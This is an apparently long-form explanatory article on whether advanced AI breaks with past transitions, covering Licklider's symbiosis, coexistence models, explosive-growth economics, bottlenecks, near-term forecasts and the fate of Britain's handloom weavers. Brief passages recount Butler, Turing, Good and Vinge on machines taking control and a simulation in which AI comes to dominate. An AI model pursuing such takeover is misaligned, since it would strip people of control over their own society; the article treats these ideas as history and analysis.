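# Does AI break with historical precedent? Past transitions as guides to living with advanced AI

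## The question, and what would count as a break with the past

In writing about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence, coexistence means that humans and AI systems act in the same society indefinitely, so laws, firms, schools and states must keep adapting. People trying to predict how coexistence might go usually start from earlier upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution, electrification or the atomic bomb. Whether those precedents are any guide depends on how closely AI resembles the technologies behind them, and economists and computer scientists disagree about that. Their disagreement is more about advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people now do for pay, than about today's systems.

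### Coexistence, control and rivalry

Coexistence competes with two other pictures of AI. In one, AI is a tool, and all is well if it obeys its user within the limits its designer set. In the other, AI is a rival that people must defeat before it defeats them. Engineers can solve a control problem, and one side can win a contest, but coexistence has no end point. A society that contains AI systems has to keep controlling particular machines and may keep coming into conflict with some of them. It has to handle both through institutions, while the machines and the people change.

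The closest precursor of the idea is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds in the ovary of the fig, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. Licklider wanted people and computers to depend on each other as closely. He distinguished this from the "mechanically extended man" of older engineering, in which a human supplied all the direction and the machine only extended the human arm or eye. He also distinguished it from systems whose designers had aimed for full automation but fell short, leaving human operators with the functions that had proved infeasible to automate.

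In his partnership people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the very improbable cases. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them and plot the output. His evidence was homely. In 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: hunting for information, plotting graphs, converting six sets of measurements into comparable form. (He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.)

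Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought the interim might last 10 years, or 15, or 500. His symbiosis is therefore a stage that lasts while each partner can do what the other cannot. He left open what comes after it, which is roughly where the long-run question about coexistence begins.

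Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, a preprint of April 2026, proposes "conditional mutualism under governance" in place of obedience, the ideal behind Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In ecology, mutualism is a relation from which both species gain. People get memory, prediction and labour from AI systems, which in turn need people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. The relation is conditional because mutualism in nature can turn into exploitation when circumstances change, and governance is meant to prevent this. The comparison is to the structure of the exchange, and Chakraborty does not claim that AI is literally another species.

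The preprint turns this into a mathematical model, in which a society moves step by step towards higher values of

$$J = \alpha S + \beta U + \gamma R + \delta D - \lambda C,$$

where $S$ is safety, $U$ the benefit each side gives the other, $R$ reversibility (how easily people can undo a step), $D$ the freedom of AI systems to develop, $C$ conflict, and the Greek letters are weights. Chakraborty proves that if the damping forces in the model, governance among them, outweigh the pull of mutual dependence, the society settles into one and the same state wherever it starts. The closer the dependence, the more damping the proof requires. It is a proof about settling, though, and leaves open whether people are well off in the state where things settle.

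Simulations of a simplified version gave less reassuring results. With moderate governance, an index of coexistence reached 0.991. It fell to 0.320 with no governance, where AI came to dominate, and to 0.352 with too much governance, where AI hardly developed and people gained little from it. When Chakraborty varied the starting point, 52.5 per cent of starts led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a stagnant state of low benefit. The AI's initial level of development mattered most. The theorem rules out outcomes that depend on the starting point, so the simulated society evidently doesn't meet the theorem's condition. None of these numbers measures a real society. Chakraborty describes the runs as tests of internal consistency, and governance calms conflict in them because that effect is built into the equations. The useful part of the paper is probably the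 list of practical recommendations at the end: bounded autonomy, benefit to both sides, actions that people can reverse, protection against manipulation and dependence, decisions that people can contest, and oversight spread over many bodies.

The later of the two proposals gives more of the work to machines. In 1960 Licklider assigned pattern-matching mostly to people and gave the machine a "clearly secondary status" in it. In 2026 Chakraborty lists pattern recognition, search and routine planning as work for AI. Both have humans set the goals, but neither shows that humans would keep that role with advanced AI. Legal scholars' proposals for coexistence belong with the history of encounters between unequal peoples.

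### Three senses of a break

People who say that AI breaks with the past may mean any of three things.

A break of degree is a transition that is faster or larger than any before it but of a familiar kind. Mobile telephones, for example, spread around the world far faster than fixed lines had, and reached villages that fixed lines never did. But they still carried conversations, and existing companies and regulators handled them.

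A technology is a break of kind if it does something no earlier technology did. In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon became the first technology to carry people into the sky, but hardly anyone had to change trades because of it.

A break of response is a transition in which the ways people adapted to earlier transitions no longer work. Container shipping is a local example. London's dockers had responded to earlier machinery by bargaining over the size of work gangs or by moving to another quay, but neither helped when the container ships went to deeper berths downriver and the old docks closed. This was a break of response even though steel boxes and cranes were not new in kind and the change was much smaller than the mechanisation of farming.

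Each type of break makes precedent less useful for a different reason. If AI is a break of degree, the old mechanism may still operate, but forecasters have to adjust the timescale. If it is a break of kind, the precedent may lack what will drive events. A break of response is the most awkward of the three for optimists, because they can no longer take comfort in a long record of successful adaptation. It is also the break people most often infer too quickly, from novelty alone. The balloon, for example, was entirely new but required almost no adaptation.

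### The features that people call new

People suspected that machines might be different in kind from anything before them long before the computer existed. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day do for them what intellect had done for humans. Humans would end as the machines' domestic animals, well fed and kindly treated. Butler closed with a call for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, the servitude had already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, but one step in its argument is serious. Butler wrote that machines and people need each other until machines acquire reproductive organs of their own. The fig tree and its insect would also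 separate if either could survive alone. Two years later Butler wrote to the same newspaper with the opposite picture, describing machines as tools that extend the human body.

Alan Turing returned to the theme in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any person at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to explain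 how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity* but thought Good had stopped too soon, because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Five features recur in present arguments that AI is new, and they do not all point to the same sort of break.

- AI replaces cognitive work in general. Engines replaced muscle, and calculators replaced one mental task, so people could move to the mental work that remained. Present systems do part of that remaining work. Advanced AI would by definition do most of it, and the usual way out might then be closed, which would be a break of response.
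- AI acts on goals. A loom has no objective, whereas a user can give an AI system an objective and leave the steps to it. Chakraborty puts weight on systems that form an internal model of their surroundings, compare possible futures and choose an action accordingly. This is the clearest candidate for a break of kind, and it already applies in part to present systems.
- Developers can copy it. A surgeon takes many years to train, but a trained model can run on a second machine as soon as the second machine exists. All software has this property. What would be new is the copying of general skill.
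- AI may help to improve itself. Here too there is a partial precedent, since Butler had already noticed machinery that makes machinery, and engineers have long designed computers with computers. A break of kind would come if the loop could run without people in it. Good's argument concerned machines beyond any human, which is a stronger assumption than advanced AI.
- AI spreads fast, because it reaches users over networks that already exist. By itself this is a matter of degree. It also concerns access, and diffusion in the economists' sense (the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions, as distinct from its invention) may be a good deal slower, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology".

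People who expect continuity tend to class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. The label provides a set of past cases to check, but it does not settle the dispute, because a technology could fully meet that definition and also pursue goals or make the usual ways of adapting unworkable.

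### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 the dispute drew in a large part of the economics profession. On 13 July, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a four-sentence statement (KSAT, 2026) organised by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They name large-scale job losses as a possible risk and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing humans.

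More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days the number was approaching 2,000, including Paul Krugman from the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

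The list of signatories is broad partly because the wording is cautious. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's...* pointed out that the forecasts are all qualified by "may" and "could", and that the signatories name no policies. The only unconditional verb is "must", in the last sentence. The signatures therefore show that economists of very different politics think a break likely enough to prepare for, but not that they expect one. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Half foresaw no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain, according to a Platformer item reposted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The data available that summer did little to settle the question. The Decoder knew of no study that found a significant effect on the labour market as a whole. Researchers at the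 Federal Reserve Board had found about 500,000 fewer American programming jobs than expected over three years, but they warned against reading the figure as a count of lost positions.

The statement compares only size and speed, so on its face it claims a break of degree. Korinek, then at Anthropic on leave from the University of Virginia, went further in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release. He argued that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, too few to improvise institutions along the way. In that way, a break of degree could become a break of response. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed for a different reason. In remarks quoted by Axios, he objected to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, an objection that would hold even if the transition were slow.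 He wants developers to change course.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution rejected the whole exercise. He wrote in a post that he was glad no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and he thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection has force against steering by officials who do not yet know what they face, and the statement gives them little guidance. It has less force against the request for research, which comes first in the same sentence of the statement. Cochrane is also arguing from precedent, citing the steam engine because nobody steered it, just as Korinek cites it because it took decades. Even Vinge, who held that old models would have to be discarded, had only analogies to offer when he asked what would follow superhuman machines, and he chose the rise of humankind.

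Since both camps reason from the past, it helps to ask the same three questions about every case. What did the newcomer replace or overturn, such as muscle, a skill, a livelihood or a balance of power? What let people adapt, and how long did they need? Would people still be able to adapt that way if the newcomer were advanced AI? The last question is the hardest, because a way of adapting can work for two centuries while depending on something no one had reason to notice, such as a supply of tasks that only people could do.

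## Farming, industry and the speed of economic growth

The economists' statement of July 2026 compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which was the second time the human economy moved to a far higher rate of growth. The first came with farming. Some people infer that a third acceleration is possible and that advanced AI would be its likely cause. They expect it could bring explosive growth of roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times as fast as today's richest economies grow. At 30 per cent, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. Income per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, which doubles it every 35 years.

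### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) treated the history of the world economy as a succession of growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates start from population, which was roughly proportional to output as long as most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson found that three exponential curves, joined together, were enough to fit the data.

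| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

If the next mode sped up growth as much as industry did, world output would double every 2.3 weeks (6.3 years divided by 144). If it sped up growth as much as farming did, output would double every 1.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow several million-fold in a year. Hanson called these numbers fantastic, but added that similar forecasts would have looked just as fantastic before the earlier transitions. In the abstract of the final version, dated December 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In the paper itself, however, he wrote that such a change is hard to rule out if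 one takes the model seriously and expects the next transition to resemble the earlier ones.

The pattern is weak evidence because it consists of only two ratios. One of them depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, which means growth of about 12 per cent a year, and the world economy has never come near that. Hanson got the figure by treating the twentieth century as part of a long, slow changeover that would pass its midpoint in 2020. He also tried adding four exponential curves together, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, and gave industry a doubling time of 15 years. The next doubling time then came out anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, which is still dramatic, but four years is about 90 times as long as the 2.3 weeks from his preferred version. Because two models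 that fit the past almost equally well can differ this much, the past data don't settle what the next doubling time would be.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much the economy would grow by 2000. It actually grew 37-fold, while the four-curve version predicted 35-fold and his preferred version predicted 22-fold. His preferred version also did badly on timing. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

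Even if the forecasts prove wrong, it may still be true that a new mode of growth would feel more abrupt if it competed with the old economy for resources both need. Farming and foraging competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced foraging abruptly by the standards of the time. Industry mostly complemented farming, with factories making better ploughs that freed more workers for factories, so the changeover was gradual.

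### Smooth acceleration, and why it stopped

In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), saw one continuous acceleration in much the same history where Hanson saw jumps. His colleague Tom Davidson, summarising the result in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), writes that growth of world output first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the next took about five hundred.

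A simple equation produces this shape:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{c}, \qquad c > 1,$$

where $Y$ is output and $a$ is a constant. If $c$ were exactly 1, output would grow at the same percentage rate for ever. With $c$ above 1, the percentage rate $aY^{c-1}$ rises as the economy gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed factor. An endless series of doublings then fits into a finite number of years, in the way that $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots$ adds up to 2. Extrapolated from the historical data, the curve reaches infinity by 2047. That is a sign that the equation must fail before then. Roodman's fuller statistical model gives a date for the first year of growth above 30 per cent, with a median of 2043 and an 80 per cent range from 2034 to 2065.

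The model behind the 2043 date does not include AI, so the date is not a forecast about AI. Growth accelerates in the model through a feedback loop in which more ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. In rich countries the loop broke around 1880, when fertility began to fall even though incomes were rising. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady 2 per cent a head. World growth since 1960 has been much slower than Roodman's equation predicts, as one would expect if the equation describes an economy in which extra output increases the population.

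The smooth curve also fits the Industrial Revolution poorly, because growth around that time was faster than it predicts, which favours a single large step over a steady climb. In favour of the smooth curve, Davidson cites a test by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were isolated from one another. Their technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the order of their populations in 10,000 BC, as the loop would predict, though Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) found the revolution almost perfectly on trend, using what it called a very crude analysis. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, suspects that the smooth model overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times, and sees less reason than others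 do to expect a future growth explosion.

Better statistics will probably not settle this. A modeller commenting on Garfinkel's essay conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to plain argument. The case for a third acceleration depends on how convincing the proposed mechanism is.

### Labour that can be built

Davidson's proposal is that AI could close the broken loop again, with machines in the place of the missing people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work the idea out in equations. Their starting point is a standard production function,

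$$Y = A\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3},$$

where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, and $A$ is the level of technology.

Suppose first that the number of workers is fixed. Doubling the machines raises output by only 23 per cent, and doubling output takes ten times as many machines, because the workers are already busy. Each new machine adds less than the one before, until the extra output barely covers wear and tear. Saving more therefore cannot keep the economy growing without more people or better ideas.

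Now suppose that an AI system can do whatever a worker does. A firm can then order labour in the way it orders machines. If it doubles both, output doubles, and the next doubling works just as well. Let society save a share $s$ of its output and spend a fraction $f$ of those savings on AI workers costing $c$ dollars each, with the rest going into ordinary capital. Leaving depreciation aside, Erdil and Besiroglu's equations then give a steady growth rate of

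$$g = sA\left(\frac{f}{c}\right)^{0.7}(1-f)^{0.3}.$$

This growth needs no new ideas. It rises with the saving rate, $s$, and falls as AI workers become more expensive. With American figures for capital and the workforce, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 \times s^{10/7}$ dollars. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000. They divided an estimate of the brain's computing rate, $10^{15}$ operations a second, by the number of operations a second that a dollar of hardware could perform in 2023. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

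The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If an AI worker costs ten times as much, growth at the same saving rate drops from 30 per cent to about 6, before depreciation. An estimate of the brain's computing rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and so could the assumption that software will use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does. The worker in the formula also does physical jobs such as laying bricks and lifting patients, which goes beyond advanced AI in the sense of AI that does most cognitive work. Saving may also change as incomes change. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, an article of October 2026, describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which annual growth is 11.7 or 2.2 per cent depending only on how saving responds to automation.

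Ideas strengthen the argument because any number of factories can use the same design at once, while a machine can work in only one. Doubling workers and machines therefore doubles output even without new ideas, and more than doubles it if the extra workers also have new ideas. But ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity halves about every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu take an exponent of 0.32 from the same work, which means that permanently doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 per cent.

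Growth speeds up if the exponents of all the inputs that extra output can buy more of add up to more than 1, and otherwise it does not. While extra output still fed more people, those inputs were labour, capital and ideas, and the sum was $0.7 + 0.3 + 0.32 = 1.32$, less something for land. After fertility fell, extra output no longer added labour, which left 0.62. AI labour would bring labour's exponent back into the sum, because extra output could buy more of it.

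*Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that Britain's take-off plausibly came from technology that let producers do without land, the fixed input that had limited growth until then. That shift alone could have produced the growth that followed. AI would let producers do without human labour in the same way. The post adds that present data reveal little about how close this is, mainly because nobody has worked out how much human labour still goes into supplying AI.

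Some economists dispute the theory behind these predictions. They think institutions such as secure property rights matter more than the number of people having ideas, in which case a larger workforce, human or artificial, might achieve less. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", and warn that they are using the models far outside the range of past experience. Davidson thinks explosive growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible. Under the same theory, economic growth would fall without AI labour, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

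### One acceleration, three yardsticks

Davidson also argues, without relying on theory, that another tenfold rise in growth, from 3 to 30 per cent, has some precedent because growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per cent. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, rejects this step in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* because the ratio depends on a starting figure that nobody knows. If early growth was 0.03 per cent, the rise was a hundredfold. If it was often zero, the rise was infinite, but nobody would conclude from this that infinite growth is next. It is more certain that growth rose by about 3 percentage points, and a second rise of that size would take world growth to about 6 per cent.

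In his reply to Jones, Davidson granted that the ratio is fragile and proposed counting only growth rates that societies kept up through several doublings, which rules out starting figures close to zero. He also told a story about two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, so it might do so again and reach 3 per cent. The other objects that all anyone has ever seen is a rise of 0.3 points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years is absurd. The second economist sounds more careful but is wrong. The story is a good answer to anyone who dismisses 30 per cent growth out of hand, but it gives no reason to expect such growth, and Davidson does not claim that it does.

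Matt Clancy's "Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?" (July 2026) instead measures acceleration against the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth. By that measure, an acceleration as unusual as Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would raise growth today to only about 2.8 per cent a year.

So a repeat of the Industrial Revolution means growth of 30, 6 or 2.8 per cent, depending on whether one multiplies, adds or compares with normal variation. The historical record gives no basis for choosing among these methods. Someone who believes in the loop between output and ideas has a theoretical reason to multiply, but the forecast then rests mainly on that theory, and the precedent adds little.

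Jones also worried about the size of the increase. After 25 years of growth at 30 per cent a year, people would be roughly 1,000 times as rich as now, whereas American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving. Davidson replied that much early progress went into feeding more people rather than raising incomes, and that ten years at 30 per cent would equal about a century of recent progress. Jones accepted the first point and agreed that a limited burst, of a decade for example, is more plausible than sustained growth at that rate.

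### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a task or input that cannot be sped up and so limits the gain from speeding up everything else. Jones thinks bottlenecks determine how much AI can speed up growth, and gives farming as his example. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Yet because food became so cheap, agriculture shrank from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Computing power has become cheaper by more than 30 per cent a year for decades without visibly speeding up growth in the economy as a whole. People spend what they save on things that are still slow, such as mending a broken leg or getting across town, and those things come to dominate the economy.

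The arithmetic is easiest to see when tasks follow one another and none can be skipped. Suppose that a share $u$ of the total time cannot be shortened, and that AI makes everything else $m$ times faster. Output per hour then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{u + (1-u)/m}.$$

Suppose $u$, the share of the work that AI does not speed up, is 20 per cent. If AI makes the rest ten times faster, the overall gain is 3.6-fold. If it makes the rest a hundred times faster, the gain is 4.8-fold. However fast the rest becomes, the gain cannot exceed five-fold unless someone finds a way to shorten the remaining fifth.

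The five-fold limit applies to the level of output, though, not to how fast the economy reaches it. A five-fold gain adds about 3.3 percentage points to annual growth if spread over 50 years, and about 17 per cent a year if it happens within a decade. A bottleneck can therefore end a growth explosion without preventing one. Much depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology, a question on which the history of electric power is relevant.

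Cruder versions of the argument are common. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times (October 2026), estimates that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would add only 20 per cent to output. If the tasks had to be done in sequence, it would add 11 per cent. The estimate may well be a correct guess about present systems, but it has little bearing on advanced AI, because it assumes that only a fifth of the economy changes and that productivity there merely doubles.

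Real economies are less rigid than a sequence of tasks, because people can substitute cheap things for expensive ones. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no substitution is possible. In their exchange, Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per head would rise by just 50 per cent. Davidson redid the calculation with an elasticity of two thirds, which he takes as standard, and found that income would rise four-fold. In his formula, income is multiplied by $u^{1/\rho}$, where $u$ is the share of tasks AI cannot do and $\rho$ is $-\tfrac12$ at that elasticity. The same formula gives Jones's answer if the elasticity is about 0.37. If the elasticity is two thirds and 20 per cent of tasks are left to people, income rises 25-fold.

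Much of the disagreement over bottlenecks thus depends on how easily tasks can replace one another, which nobody can yet measure for an economy with AI labour. The research group Epoch AI built a model in which growth could exceed 20 per cent a year once AI had automated just 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent required automating 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the result surprising, and how soon it arrives in the model depends on how substitutable the tasks are.

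Davidson expects AI to keep driving growth after it reaches the first bottleneck. He thinks AI systems could act as doctors, teachers and business advisers without any new infrastructure, then turn to robots or life extension when people had enough advice. Some people already consume over $1 million a year, while average world output is about $10,000 a head, so he argues that raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold gain without any new kinds of goods. Jones found this unconvincing. Poor countries already fail to use existing technology, usually because of weak property rights, corruption or conflict, and he saw no explanation of how AI would fix those problems. He also expects doctors and lawyers to resist being replaced. Davidson replied that one region that let AI do the work would outgrow the rest, and the others would have to follow or become economically unimportant. He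 may be right about resistance from professions, but his reply does less to answer the travel example in Jones's review, where adding self-driving cars to a road does not get anyone across town faster because that requires inventing a better way to travel.

### Forecasts for the next few years

People who build AI tend to forecast much faster growth than economists do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speaks of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay "Situational Awareness", of 30 per cent and beyond. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas quote and disagree with both. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline and add that even this would be massive. They think an explosion in AI capabilities has begun, but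 doubt that capabilities turn into output quickly. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they do not contradict Davidson, whose question runs to the end of the century.

Older estimates by economists were lower still. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a Goldman Sachs forecast from March 2023 of an extra 1.5 percentage points of annual growth, and one of 2.8 points from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek two months later. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even with incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they may differ less over AI than over their prior beliefs. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth would judge the same AI system differently from someone who starts from 10,000 years of acceleration.

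Future growth can also be estimated from investment, because firms are spending so much on AI that the spending makes sense only if they expect large returns. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this reasoning to derive between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative growth by 2030, and expected long-run growth of about 7 per cent a year with substantial risk. The range is wide, and investors can be wrong, as they were about railways.

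The most detailed near-term numbers come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and has an interest in the answer. In September 2026 its Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the American economy up to 2030. Korinek, one of the organisers of the July statement, led the work with the economist Charles Jones (not the reviewer Benjamin Jones). The paper treats every occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which AI takes over, and follows displaced workers as they look for other jobs. It offers three scenarios and attaches no probabilities to them.

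| Scenario | What it assumes | Annual growth by 2030 | Output in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | AI matters about as much as the internet did | less than half a point above normal | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | AI can do half of knowledge work, but firms use it for only part of that | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself, and firms adopt it very fast | 15.4% | 32.4% higher |

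Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* gives the assumptions and output figures, and a Romanian report, Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*, gives the two higher growth rates. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts output at about $31 trillion in January 2026 and, in the extreme scenario, at $44.4 trillion by January 2030. Growth in that scenario averages a little over 9 per cent a year and is fastest at the end.

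Even the extreme scenario, which already assumes a great deal, falls short of explosive growth. Its horizon is short, and it assumes that only knowledge work is automated, so most physical work remains a bottleneck. The substantial scenario is close to both the Moll and Imas baseline and the median answer in Anthropic's August 2026 survey of American adults. Anthropic's commercial interest could bias the scenarios in either direction, since a firm that sells AI gains from talk of a boom and loses from talk of mass unemployment, and the extreme scenario contains both. A fairer criticism is that the outputs follow closely from the inputs, so a user who assumes rapid adoption gets rapid growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that he expects the technology to improve very fast but spread through the economy more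 slowly than people think.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The extreme scenario probably also needs AI that repeatedly improves itself, as Business Today reports. This process is behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and is a narrower form of the feedback loop between ideas and output. If self-improvement is going to drive the economy, it should appear first in the laboratories that build AI, where the workers are already digital and managers are keen to use them.

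Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its own AI research Claude leads, but the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration. The index can rise without research speeding up, because it counts tasks that AI has taken over, and a project may still take just as long. Suppose a team spends 60 per cent of its time waiting for experiments to run. If AI did all the other work instantly, the team would go only 1.7 times as fast. To double the team's pace, AI would have to halve the total time the project takes, which would mean cutting the waiting too.

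AI researchers wait mostly for computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. In the same kind of formula as before, this offhand guess implies an exponent of about 0.7 on computing power. If the remaining 0.3 is the exponent on researchers, ten times as many of them, human or artificial, would double the pace of research on the same chips. This is the reverse of the earlier problem, because the shortage is of chips rather than workers.

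Whether the shortage lasts depends on how far AI research can relieve it. More efficient algorithms get more out of each chip, and in Davidson's full loop a richer economy also builds more chips, so computing power grows with the economy. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, and other sciences face delays too. Jones imagines an AI that needs a larger particle collider to decide between its theories and has to wait for it to be built.

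## British workers during the Industrial Revolution

Faster growth does not guarantee higher wages. Economists who make this point usually cite Britain between about 1780 and 1850, when output per worker rose, average pay lagged behind it, and some skilled workers lost nearly everything. In the argument about AI, some people stress that British work and wages recovered, while others stress that the recovery took as long as a working life.

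### The handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth means spinning raw cotton into yarn, then weaving the yarn into cloth. Machines transformed spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Weavers still worked looms by hand in their cottages, and there were too few of them to use up the cheap yarn. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that their pay rose from 75 old pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. In the best years they reportedly worked four days a week.

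Many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn and cost little to start. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore treat spinning as a case in which workers found new jobs quickly. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, is more pessimistic. Women all over England had spun at home, and when factory yarn undercut them, their families had to live on the husband's wage alone. Allen traces much of the period's rural poverty to this loss.

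The weavers' high pay also made it worthwhile to replace them. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. It could still compete because cloth was expensive, factories ran longer hours than cottages, and the women who tended it earned less than handloom weavers. A machine that prepared the yarn in advance also let one weaver, with an assistant, run two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers' pay had stayed at its 1770s level relative to building labourers' pay, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to break even, a speed engineers reached only around 1820. Ulster provides a rough test of this reasoning because wages there were low. Manufacturers there still wove linen by hand in the 1840s and turned to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made workers scarce.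 By the same logic, well-paid desk work is attractive for AI developers to automate.

Allen's figures for Britain show how the two technologies changed places:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | | |
| 1806 | 184,000 | | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
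| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

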